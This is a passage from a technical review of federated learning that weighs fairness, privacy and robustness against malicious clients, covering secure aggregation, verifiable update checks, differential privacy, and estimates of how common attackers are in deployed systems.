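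Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, repeated Chang and Shokri's attack alongside two others, with five fairness methods and six real datasets. They found that risk did not rise uniformly. The type of constrained training that Chang and Shokri used generally reduced risk the most for random forests, which combine many trees, but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Chang and Shokri tested only single trees and neural networks, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

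Suleymanov and colleagues found that the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, with or without a fairness method. Their explanation is that one person's influence on how the model treats a subgroup is roughly proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the subgroup's size. Removing one person from a subgroup of 20 therefore changes the model's predictions for that subgroup about 50 times as much as removing one from a subgroup of 1,000.

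Both studies trained on pooled data and attacked only the finished model. A federated server or client has access to many versions of the model, so the risk could be higher, but neither study measured that risk.

### Adding noise to fairness scores

One defence is to add random noise to each score before releasing it. The standard Laplace mechanism must allow for the worst case, in which a group has only two members and one person's attribute can change the gap by about a half. Hamman and colleagues' alternative, Attribute-Conceal, uses the actual group sizes and usually needs less noise. For 100 people, 40 scores and $\varepsilon = 10$, they report an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.237 for the Laplace mechanism. The attack did no better than guessing. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the error fell to 0.0007, but the attack was right 67 per cent of the time.

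These errors are hard to reconcile with the published formula. With a minority of 10 people, 40 scores and $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula gives noise with a typical size of about 9, although the gap can never exceed 1. The real loss of accuracy may therefore be much greater than reported.

The same formula gives smaller errors when groups are large and few scores are released. For one score on two groups of 1,000 people, the typical error at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about 0.012. That would be small enough to detect a gap of 0.10, but too large to distinguish FairFed's gap of 0.017 on Adult from a slightly smaller one. Releasing 40 scores under the same total privacy guarantee raises the typical error to about 1.9, which makes the scores useless. A method that needs a score in every round is therefore much harder to protect than a single audit at the end.

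Clients that do not trust the server can add the noise themselves. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, propose this for measuring performance differences between demographic groups, and rely on the large number of devices in existing systems to average out the noise. In a simple version with two groups and $\varepsilon = 1$, each phone reports its owner's true group 73 per cent of the time and the other group 27 per cent. After the server corrects for the false answers, its estimate of a group's share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points with 100 phones, but only 0.1 points with a million.

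Small groups need the most privacy protection, but the noise that protects them also distorts their fairness measurements the most. *Access Denied* (2025), which examined what data auditors need, found that fairness audits can become unreliable with fewer than 1,000 people, and advises against a very low $\varepsilon$ for small samples. It also found synthetic data "highly misleading" for auditing, which is a concern for GuardFed because it measures fairness partly on synthetic records.

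### Computing the score under encryption

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without learning anything except the result. Clients could use it to compute a pooled fairness gap without revealing their group counts or anyone's race. Unlike adding noise, it need not make the measurement less accurate, but it requires more computation.

The result can still reveal private data, however. Hamman and colleagues' attack uses only correct scores, so it would work equally well if the compliance team had calculated them under encryption. Hamman and colleagues note that earlier researchers recognised this limit and turned to differential privacy.

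Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal which group a customer belongs to. Suppose the bank with 20 minority customers reports only whether its gap exceeds 0.10. After the model approves one more customer, the answer is "no" if that customer belongs to the minority and "yes" otherwise. Encryption therefore has to be combined with noise, which makes the measurement less accurate, or with a limit on the number of answers, which makes it less frequent.

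### Measuring fairness without sensitive attributes

Performance-fairness methods such as q-FFL and FairMean do not require data on race or sex, so they avoid this leak. However, they cannot measure gaps between demographic groups.

Another option is to estimate the missing attribute from a proxy, such as a person's postcode. Hamman and colleagues cite researchers who recommend this and others who object that proxies often underestimate bias. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and the proxy assigns 80 per cent of each group correctly, regardless of the model's decisions. The measured rates are then 56 and 44 per cent, so a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12. The server can correct for the proxy's error rate if it is known, but measuring it requires some people's true attributes. Using a proxy also doesn't fully protect privacy, because it means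 inferring something people may have chosen not to disclose.

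## Privacy protections that hide updates from the server

Most of the defences described so far require the server to inspect each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Researchers have tried to restore some of that inspection with cryptographic proofs, encrypted computation and special hardware.

### How the masks cancel

Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 10, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so that 118 becomes 18 and −15 becomes 85. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that the server does not know: 40 for clients 1 and 2, 71 for clients 1 and 3, and 20 for clients 2 and 3. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

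| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +40, +71 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | −40, +20 | 85 |
| 3 | 10 | −71, −20 | 19 |

The three numbers add up to 118, or 18 modulo 100, which is the true total. In general, client $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji} \pmod R ,$$

where $x_i$ is its update, $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, and $R$ is the modulus. Each masked update looks like a random number on its own, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains. Real updates are long lists of decimals, so clients first round the entries to whole numbers and then mask each one.

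If client 1 loses its connection before sending anything, the other two numbers add up to 4 instead of 15, because the masks 40 and 71 no longer cancel. Clients therefore exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server reconstruct the missing masks. But if client 1 was only slow, the server could remove the masks from its late message and read the update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prevents this by giving each client a second, private mask. For any one client, the other clients help reveal either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

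In the original protocol, every client shares a mask with every other client. A later version pairs each client with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's communication from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$ for $N$ clients.

The sums can still leak information. If clients 1 and 2 take part in the next round without client 3 and their updates barely change, the total falls from 18 to 8 and the server learns that client 3's update was about 10. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research on this problem and on another attack, in which a malicious server sends different models to different clients.

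### Which methods still work

A server that sees only the total of the updates cannot calculate their median. For example, the updates 3, 5 and 10 have the same total as 6, 6 and 6, but the median is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. The server also cannot use the total to find the length of the longest update or its distance from the others.

| Method | What the server needs | Under secure aggregation |
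|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | The sum of the updates, weighted by sample count | Works, but the server can't check the counts |
| q-FFL, FairMean | The sum of updates that clients have already weighted by loss | Works, but the server can't check the losses |
| FairFed | Totals of clients' fairness statistics and weighted models | Works, but the server can't check the statistics or weights |
| Fairis, RFFL | Each client's update, and for Fairis its fairness score | Does not work |
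| H-nobs, Krum, median | Each update, to rank it or compare it with others | Does not work |
| FLTrust, GuardFed | Each update, to test it against the server's own data | Does not work |

Secure aggregation therefore allows fair weighting if clients apply the weights themselves, but it hides the evidence that would expose a false loss or score. If client 3 sends 60 instead of 10, the server receives a total of 68 and can't tell whether anyone cheated, or which client did.

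### Proving that a hidden update is not too long

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), clients check one another's hidden updates using secret sharing. To hide the number 5, a client can choose a random line that passes through 5 at $x=0$, such as $5+2x$, and give three other clients its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$, which are 7, 9 and 11. One share does not reveal the number (in practice, the arithmetic is again modular), but any two determine the line. If another client hides 3 in the line $3+4x$, its shares are 7, 11 and 15. Adding the two sets of shares gives 14, 20 and 26, which lie on the line $8+6x$, so the clients can reveal the total of 8 without revealing 5 or 3. Curves of higher degree take more shares to reconstruct, which protects against groups of colluding clients.

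In EIFFeL, each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares for the other clients. Those clients check the proof together, and the server uses the surplus shares to correct false answers from malicious clients. The server then receives the sum of the updates that passed. It can choose any check that uses only one client's update and public information. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested a limit on the update's length, a limit on its distance from a reference update, and two comparisons of direction.

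*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) focuses on limiting the size of updates and makes it much more efficient to prove that clients comply. Each client sends a commitment, a short code that fixes its update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the limit. One version, ACORN-detect, stops the round if a client cheats, so a single attacker can block training. Another, ACORN-robust, finds and removes the cheaters but needs more rounds of messages. Armadillo, by Ma and colleagues, also removes cheaters and always needs three rounds.

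| System | What it verifies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any public check on a single update | 2.4 seconds per training round with 100 clients and 1,000 parameters; 132 MB per client with 10,000 parameters |
| ACORN-detect | Size of the update | 1.03 MB per client with 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters, compared with 0.7 MB for an unprotected update |
| ACORN-robust | Size of the update, and removes cheaters | 1.35 MB in the same setting; usually 9 to 13 rounds of messages |
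| Armadillo | Size of the update, and removes cheaters | 0.66 MB and about 15 seconds of computation per client with 16,000 parameters; 3 rounds of messages |

EIFFeL's communication grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues estimate that it would need 240 GB per client in a setting where ACORN-detect needs about 1 MB. In Ma and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds, mostly because the server must wait for slow clients in every round. Armadillo is meant for small models, and it protects privacy only if the server follows the procedure. Ma and colleagues argue that the claim that ACORN-detect withstands a malicious server lacks a valid proof.

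Systems that split each update between several servers can also check its length as a vector. For updates with many values, *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) reduced the extra communication this check requires to a few per cent, whereas earlier methods had increased communication 16 to 32 times.

### What a limit on length leaves open

Suppose a model has two parameters, one that mainly affects the majority and one that mainly affects a minority. The updates (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but if the first helps both groups, the second helps the majority and harms the minority. Both would pass if participants had to prove only that an update's length is at most 5. Gao and colleagues' bias attack would probably pass too, because it changed the parameters only slightly.

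The limit can also undo fair weighting. In the earlier example, q-FFL at $q=1$ made the gradient of the client with a loss of 2.5 five times as long as the other clients' gradients. If the server allows twice the ordinary length, this client must shorten its gradient by 60 per cent to pass, whether it is the honest clinic with the old scanner or a client with corrupted labels.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a limit on update length provides. Bell and colleagues cite one study that found it sufficient against untargeted attacks on real deployments with many devices, and another that found it ineffective against sustained attacks on rare kinds of input. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks designed to evade each defence, with 10 of 100 clients malicious. The table shows the global model's accuracy in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

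| Check on hidden updates | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with a limit based on clients' updates | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Length, with a limit based on public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Direction | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR: accuracy on other clients' data | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

All four checks kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 77 and 80 per cent under standard attacks such as label flipping, so tests with only these attacks would not have revealed the weakness of the first three.

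In principle, EIFFeL could check fairness by running each hidden model on a set of test records. But the check has to be public, so the clients would see the records, including people's sensitive attributes, and an attacker could tailor a model to those records. The check would also require much more computation than those Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), designers of such systems usually have clients prove only simple statements, to limit how much computation the clients must do.

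### Robust rules on hidden updates

SLVR uses secure multi-party computation to avoid needing public test data. Clients split their updates and some of their records into shares and send them to a group of computers, most of which must be honest. These computers test each client's model on other clients' records without seeing the models or the records. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, 21 clients supply the test records for each model. The computers discard the five highest and five lowest changes in accuracy, average the other 11, and keep the 90 models with the best averages.

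In Choi and colleagues' tests, malicious clients gave one another the best possible score and everyone else the worst, and SLVR still achieved the results in the table. SLVR may treat minorities less well, because if no more than five of the 21 test sets contain a minority's data, the rule can discard every score that shows how much a minority client's model helps. The rule also removes ten clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. Replacing accuracy with a fairness gap would let the computers measure group fairness, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

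Standard robust rules take a lot of computation to run on hidden numbers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can't take a shortcut that depends on a hidden value, because the shortcut would reveal something about the value. Even comparing two numbers therefore always takes as many steps as the worst case, and sorting requires many comparisons.

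*PRoVeFL* (2026) runs several robust aggregation rules on updates split between two or more servers. Krum and the trimmed mean compare every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of clients. FLTrust compares each update only with the server's own, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clients. With 200 clients, this means 19,900 pairs for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 200 comparisons for FLTrust. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) runs Krum on shares held by the clients, and the communication each client needs to compute the distances between updates also grows with the square of the number of clients. Both systems hide the updates, but their robust rules still tend to reject unusual honest clients.

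Lesaignoux and colleagues address a different threat, a server that applies the rule dishonestly. Their server proves to outsiders that it excluded the right updates and averaged the rest correctly. Generating and checking the proofs takes minutes, and the average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4 per cent. But the server sees every update, because they thought hiding the updates as well would be too much for one paper.

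Trusted hardware can also hide updates from the server. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner is meant to be unable to read. Clients can send encrypted updates to it, and the program inside can decrypt them, apply any robust or fair rule, and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention one such system, SEAR. This approach avoids most of the overhead of cryptographic proofs, but clients have to trust the manufacturer, and their updates could be exposed if someone finds a way to read the protected memory.

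### How clipping and noise affect small groups and attackers

The finished model can reveal private data even when individual updates are hidden, so systems often add differential privacy. Its clipping step caps each client's influence, which limits an attacker but can also be unfair to a small group. In the earlier one-parameter model, nine clients' data fit best at 0 and the tenth client's at 10. The gradients of their losses are $2w$ and $2(w-10)$, and plain averaging settles at $w=1$. If the server clips every gradient to a length of 2, the tenth client's gradient is cut to that length, and training settles where $9 \times 2w = 2$, or $w = 0.11$. The tenth client's loss rises from 81 to 98, while each other client's loss falls from 1 to 0.01.

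If the tenth client is malicious and pretends that its data fit best at 1,000, plain averaging moves the parameter to 100, while clipping keeps it at 0.11.

Noise also affects small groups more. Suppose 1,000 clients send gradients clipped to a length of 1, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10. If 500 clients agree on a direction, they can contribute up to 500, which is 50 times the noise. Ten clients with unusual data can contribute at most 10, about the same as the noise. *SoK* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) surveys research on what makes private learning unfair.

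Demelius and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that choosing training settings specifically for private models can improve the balance between accuracy and fairness, but does not reliably remove the unequal effect. Each round of tuning also leaks some private information. A variant designed to reduce that effect was also sensitive to its settings.

If the privacy guarantee covers whole clients, it limits what one attacker can do. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one client can make any outcome at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. For five colluding clients the factor is $e^5$ (about 148), so the protection weakens quickly as more attackers collude. The protection also requires somebody other than the attacker to enforce the clipping. A server that uses secure aggregation can't clip individual updates, but it can require clients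 to prove that they have clipped them, as in ACORN.

Rance and Svoboda tested a weak form of differential privacy as a defence. On census records, it increased the difference in accuracy between common and uncommon data by a median of 51.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the trimmed mean and 0.5 for Krum. Overall accuracy fell from 84.8 to 75.7 per cent. A model that always answered "no" would score about the same, so the defence may have destroyed most of what the model had learned. On CIFAR-10, the defence left accuracy high without an attack but did not stop their attack on fairness, which cut accuracy from 93.6 to 17.6 per cent.

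### Can a server tell a minority client from an attacker?

Rance and Svoboda argue that the conflict between fairness and robustness isn't specific to any one defence, because a server that can't see clients' data can't always distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker. They call learning "private" when the data stay with the clients. Their server still sees every update, so the problem arises even without secure aggregation.

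Their main example has six clients and a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The model should learn the OR function, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. No client's data includes the input (1, 1).

| Input | Clients that have it | Correct answer for OR | Correct answer for "copy the second input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | All six | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Five | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Only the sixth | 1 | 0 |

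Without a defence, the model answered every case correctly. With Krum or the trimmed mean, the server treated the sixth client as malicious and rejected its model, which halved the accuracy on that client's data. Overall accuracy was still 92 per cent. Giving more weight to unusual clients afterwards could not help, because the server had already discarded the only information about (1, 0).

Now suppose the real task is to copy the second input. The first five clients would have the same data and send the same updates as before. If the sixth client again sends a model that answers 1 for (1, 0), that answer is now wrong. The server receives identical updates in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates must accept the sixth client in both or reject it in both.

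This reasoning is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Rance and Svoboda's claim that nobody can be confident of fairness when clients are untrusted. It depends on the server knowing nothing about the disputed case. One trusted example of (1, 0) would settle the question, and a check like SLVR's could also settle it if other clients had such examples. The ambiguity in the OR example also concerns only an input that the other five clients never see. Testing the model on other clients' data can catch an attacker who harms its performance on those data.

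The argument also concerns a decision to accept or reject. A method that limits every client's influence, such as clipping, avoids that decision, although it helps the minority less and gives the attacker some power. Ditto's personal models also reduce the conflict, but Rance and Svoboda exclude personalisation as a non-standard setting.

The problem was less severe on real data than in the constructed example. The trimmed mean and Krum added at most 2 points to the difference in accuracy on the census records, and Krum consistently ranked the attacker as the least trustworthy client on CIFAR-10. However, the clients in these tests had similar data, so Sun and colleagues' tests of H-nobs, in which it often rejected honest clients with high loss, are better evidence of what happens when data differ.

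### A design that combines fairness, screening and noise

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Basharat, Bian and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide fairness, robustness and privacy together by combining q-FFL, differential privacy and two-sided norm-based screening. The researchers describe their study as apparently the first to do so both in theory and in experiments. Unlike H-nobs, which discards only the largest gradients, their method also discards the smallest, because an attacker might send very small gradients to bias training.

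In each round:

1. The server sends the current model $\theta$ to the clients.
2. Each client computes the gradient of $F_i(\theta)^{q+1}$, where $F_i$ is its loss, so a high loss makes the gradient longer.
3. The client adds random Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry and sends the result.
4. The server ranks the noisy gradients by length and discards equal numbers from both ends.
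5. It averages the rest and updates the model.

Adding the noise before sending gradients protects clients from the server as well as from outsiders. But the server must then rank gradients whose lengths depend partly on noise. A linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so at the noise level used in the experiments, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the squared length of the noise would average 1,570 and typically vary by about 25. The server could hardly distinguish a gradient of length 1 from one of length 4, because their squared lengths differ by only 15.

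**The privacy guarantee.** Basharat and colleagues set the noise by the formula

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2C^2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the most that one person's record can change the gradient. Clipping normally enforces such a limit, but the published method has no clipping step, so nothing ensures that $C$ is finite. Even if $C$ were 1, $\sigma^2=0.2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ would give $\varepsilon = 10.8$ for a single round, which is weak protection, and the standard proof of the formula covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1. Repeating the process over many rounds weakens the guarantee further.

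Clipping would conflict with q-FFL. If clients clip after weighting by loss, a badly served client can lose much of its extra weight. If they clip before weighting, a client with five times another's loss sends a gradient up to five times as long at $q=1$, and needs about five times as much noise for the same privacy.

**The robustness guarantee.** For general losses, Basharat and colleagues state that after $T$ rounds

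$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla H(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2L}{T}\bigl[H(\theta_0)-H(\theta^*)\bigr] + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{pM},$$

where $H$ is the fair objective, $\theta^*$ its best model, $L$ a measure of how quickly its gradient changes, $d$ the number of parameters, $M$ the number of clients and $p$ here the share of gradients the server keeps. As $T$ grows, only the noise term remains, so the formula implies that attackers cause no lasting error. That can't be true in general, given Peng and colleagues' proof that such an error is sometimes unavoidable when clients' data differ. The published proof includes a term for the attackers at an intermediate step, but the final formula omits it without explanation. A second theorem, for convex losses, requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious, but its bound has no term for the attackers' share either.

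### Results and remaining attacks

Basharat and colleagues tested the method on Spambase and MNIST with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On Spambase, only four of the 20 clients held spam. The table shows accuracy in per cent when attackers sent large random gradients, with the variance across clients in brackets. Every method used the same kind of noise and fair objective.

| $q$ | Two-sided screening | One-sided screening | Krum | Trimmed mean |
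|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 (189) | 92.5 (396) | 90.1 (320) | 89.0 (359) |
| 0.5 | 92.4 (156) | 92.3 (368) | 89.2 (200) | 84.1 (276) |
| 1 | 92.0 (116) | 89.1 (350) | 75.0 (63) | 59.0 (240) |

Two-sided screening was the most accurate method at every setting. Increasing $q$ from 0 to 1 reduced its variance by 39 per cent and its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Krum had a lower variance at $q=1$, but its accuracy had fallen to 75 per cent.

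The improvement over one-sided screening may arise because, for the same total number of discarded gradients, the two-sided rule removes fewer of the longest ones, which often come from badly served clients. But if all four attackers send very long gradients, the server must remove the four longest to exclude them, and it then also removes the four shortest, all from honest clients. The paper does not report how many gradients the server discarded. It also reports the variance under only one attack and one noise level, so it does not show whether more noise made accuracy less even.

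The other attacks tested were sign flipping and label flipping. An attacker that knows the rule can instead send a gradient of average length in the wrong direction. Suppose five clients' honest gradients are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5, but the third client sends −5. The server discards the shortest and longest, 3 and 7, and averages 4, −5 and 6 to get 1.67. Without screening, the average would have been 3, so the defence makes this attack more effective.

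A client can also overstate its loss as long as its gradient stays within the accepted range. A client that raises bias against a demographic group may not change its gradient's length, and the method would not detect that bias because it measures only how evenly accuracy is spread across clients.

The server still sees each client's noisy gradient, and without a limit on $C$ nobody can say how much it reveals. Secure aggregation would hide the gradient, but would also prevent the server from ranking the gradients by length. The server could instead set a fixed minimum and maximum length, and clients could use a system like EIFFeL to prove that their gradients are within these limits. The limits would have to suit honest clients whose losses differ widely and change during training, and an attacker could still choose a harmful gradient that satisfies them.

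## How common malicious clients are in deployed systems

In most of the attacks described so far, between 10 and 50 per cent of the clients were malicious. The share may be far lower in deployed systems, in which case fair methods could be safe enough to use there even though they fail in experiments.

### The production study

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the most detailed case for this view. It covers untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower overall accuracy. Earlier work on these attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and made 20 to 50 per cent of them malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

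Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, proposed much lower limits for systems with many devices. They argued that an attacker who only corrupts data could control up to 0.1 per cent of clients. They set the limit at 0.01 per cent for an attacker who alters updates, because that attacker has to break into each phone. Even this would mean breaking into 100,000 Gboard phones, which they estimated would cost $25 each, or $2.5 million in total. The attacker would also have to avoid anti-malware checks and keep up with changes to the app. They point out that people with those skills could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

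The table shows the global model's accuracy in per cent under plain averaging. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

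Simple defences reduced the damage further. When the server limited the length of updates, or used multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack within these limits caused a loss of more than about one point. Limiting the length worked about as well as the rules that need more computation. Capping the number of samples each client could use was also highly effective against data poisoning.

### Why plain averaging looks safer than it is

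The model poisoning results under plain averaging may understate the damage, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the best accuracy the model reached in any round. They also say that a single malicious update, if large enough, stops the model from learning anything more. On FEMNIST, 0.01 per cent of clients is three or four, and the server would select at least one of them in about nine out of ten runs. The reported accuracy may therefore be from before the first attack, and the final model could be useless.

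The figures are also uncertain. The table uses those in the paper's introduction, which gives the loss on FEMNIST as 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but the paper's results section gives about 5 and 2. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so that result can't describe a fixed group of attackers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the safety of plain averaging to random selection, which leaves many rounds without a malicious client. But they selected only 25 or 50 clients per round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes an English model for Gboard trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices per round. If 0.01 per cent of devices were malicious, nearly half of the rounds would include at least one. Without a limit on update length, training would probably fail within the first few rounds.

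Gboard does have such a limit. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that all of Gboard's next-word prediction neural networks now have differential privacy guarantees, which require clipping updates. The production study's results with limited updates are therefore the relevant ones, and they suggest that untargeted attacks would do little harm on Gboard.

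These results don't show that fair methods are safe, because Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test any rule that gives more weight to high losses. They also left out backdoors and attacks on group fairness. In the attack where one malicious client raised group bias while keeping accuracy, that client was one of ten, so the result is better evidence about systems whose clients are banks than about systems whose clients are phones.

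### What later studies confirm and dispute

Later work supports the claim about data poisoning. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that accuracy fell negligibly when at most 5 per cent of clients had poisoned data. Even with 40 per cent of clients, the loss was minor if each had poisoned only a quarter of its samples.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients with uneven data and unreliable connections, selected ten at random in each round, and made 1 to 10 per cent of all clients malicious. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became weak or erratic, and some noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Several still succeeded often on photographs and text. They conclude that backdoors remain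 a real threat but that earlier tests exaggerated it. Even the lowest share of malicious clients they tested, 1 per cent, is ten times the production study's limit for data poisoning and a hundred times its limit for model poisoning.

In a review of 14 software platforms for federated learning, only three offered a defence designed against poisoning. Twelve supported differential privacy, which can also limit the length of updates, but only if operators turn it on.

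The most direct challenge to Shejwalkar and colleagues concerns their assumption that operators can stop an attacker from registering thousands of fake clients. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, agree that Gboard has adequate protection but point out that applications with weaker checks may not. They assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one such device in 100 has the target application and real data.

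Mozaffari and colleagues compared the cost and effect of attacks on CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 honest clients, a median aggregation rule and 20 per cent of clients malicious. An attacker with 200 hijacked clients that held real data would pay $20,000 and reduce accuracy to 10.6 per cent, about the level of random guessing. An attacker with five hijacked clients and 244 fake ones, trained on synthetic copies of the real data, would pay $500 and reduce it to 11.5 per cent. Using only fake clients would cost $251 and reduce accuracy to 32.8 per cent. These prices are assumptions, and the cost rises with the size of the network. With a million honest clients, an attacker would need 250,000 fake ones to reach a 20 per cent share. But a small application with weak identity checks could plausibly face the malicious shares used in laboratory studies.

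Researchers still test with high shares of malicious clients. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients but makes 1 to 30 per cent of them malicious, and *FIDELIS* (2025) uses 5 to 45 per cent. These shares are useful for finding the point at which a method fails, but they are not estimates of how common attackers are.

Shejwalkar and colleagues took the production study's limits from surveys and discussions among experts, not from documented attacks on deployed systems, so these limits are not measurements either. Real attacks would be hard to count because an operator whose model is 80 per cent accurate may never learn that it could have reached 85 per cent without an attack.

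### One phone among thousands and one bank among ten

A phone keyboard and a group of banks face almost opposite risks. Suppose each phone or bank has a 0.1 per cent chance of being malicious, independently of the others. In a training round with 6,500 phones, at least one is almost certain to be malicious, but malicious phones make up only about 0.1 per cent of the total. In a group of ten banks, the chance that at least one is malicious is only 1 per cent, but a single malicious bank is 10 per cent of the group. The Swedish hospital pilot had only two healthcare providers, so one malicious provider would have been half of the network.

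The next table shows how fairness rules change these shares. As in the earlier example, each honest client has a loss of 0.5 and each malicious client has a loss of 2.5. All clients hold equal amounts of data, and the server does not limit the length of updates.

| Weighting rule | One of 6,500 phones | 0.1% of phones | One of ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.015% | 0.1% | 10% |
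| FairMean, $\kappa=\tau=1$ | 0.020% | 0.13% | 12.5% |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.08% | 0.5% | 36% |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 0.4% | 2.4% | 74% |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 32% | 76% | 99.7% |
| AFL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At $q=1$, the correction multiplies the malicious phones' weight by about five, but they still have only 0.5 per cent of the total. The objection that malicious phones are too rare to matter therefore holds for a mild correction in a large network, but not for strong corrections, since a single malicious phone gets about a third of the weight at $q=5$ and all of it under AFL. These figures overstate the risk somewhat, because honest phones with high losses would take some of that weight in a real network.

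False reports also matter more under these rules. A phone would have to report a loss about 3,600 times as high as an honest phone's to get the 36 per cent that the malicious bank gets at $q=1$. The server would reject such a report if it could see it, but secure aggregation hides individual reports. Clipping the weighted updates would limit the gain, but it would also hurt honest high-loss clients, as described earlier.

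### Which checks each deployment can afford

Google wants phones to take part in federated learning anonymously, so it can't verify who owns them. Instead, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), it uses Android's remote attestation to check that the device and the application are genuine. This makes it harder to take part with a fake client or altered software, but someone can still type misleading text on a genuine phone.

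The server cannot easily build up a reputation for each phone because, as Avent and colleagues explain, it has no lasting identifier for the phones, and each will probably take part in training a given model only once. Reviewing updates by hand is also impractical, since the Gboard model described above would involve 32.5 million updates, and checking them at one second each would take more than a year.

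Simple automatic checks are more realistic for a keyboard. The operator can limit the length of updates and the number of samples, and can collect trusted test data by asking employees to type. It can also try a new model on a small share of users before a wider release, which Avent and colleagues describe as a normal step. This trial would reveal a general drop in quality, but could miss a backdoor or harm to a small group of users.

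Trusted hardware could also let the operator screen clients' updates without seeing them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports a live trial in which Google trained a Gboard model with trusted execution environments. Training took three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, and typing speed did not fall.

A group of banks or hospitals knows who its members are, so it can sign contracts with them, audit their software and data, and track their behaviour over many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that these conditions make model poisoning impractical, because a bank would risk breaching its contract or committing a crime. They therefore tested only attacks using poisoned records from the banks' customers, and these had no effect even under plain averaging.

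That argument is plausible for sabotage but weaker for cheating. Members who are paid for their contributions have a financial reason to exaggerate the value of their data, and a contract deters this only if the other members can detect the breach. A hospital with badly labelled records can also get extra weight under q-FFL without breaking any agreement.

When a federation has few participants, people can review unusual updates individually. If a hospital's updates stand out, the other participants can ask whether it treats unusual patients and send an auditor to check. This could settle cases in which the updates alone aren't enough to tell a minority from an attacker. Trusted test data, though, are harder to obtain for a medical model than for a keyboard model.

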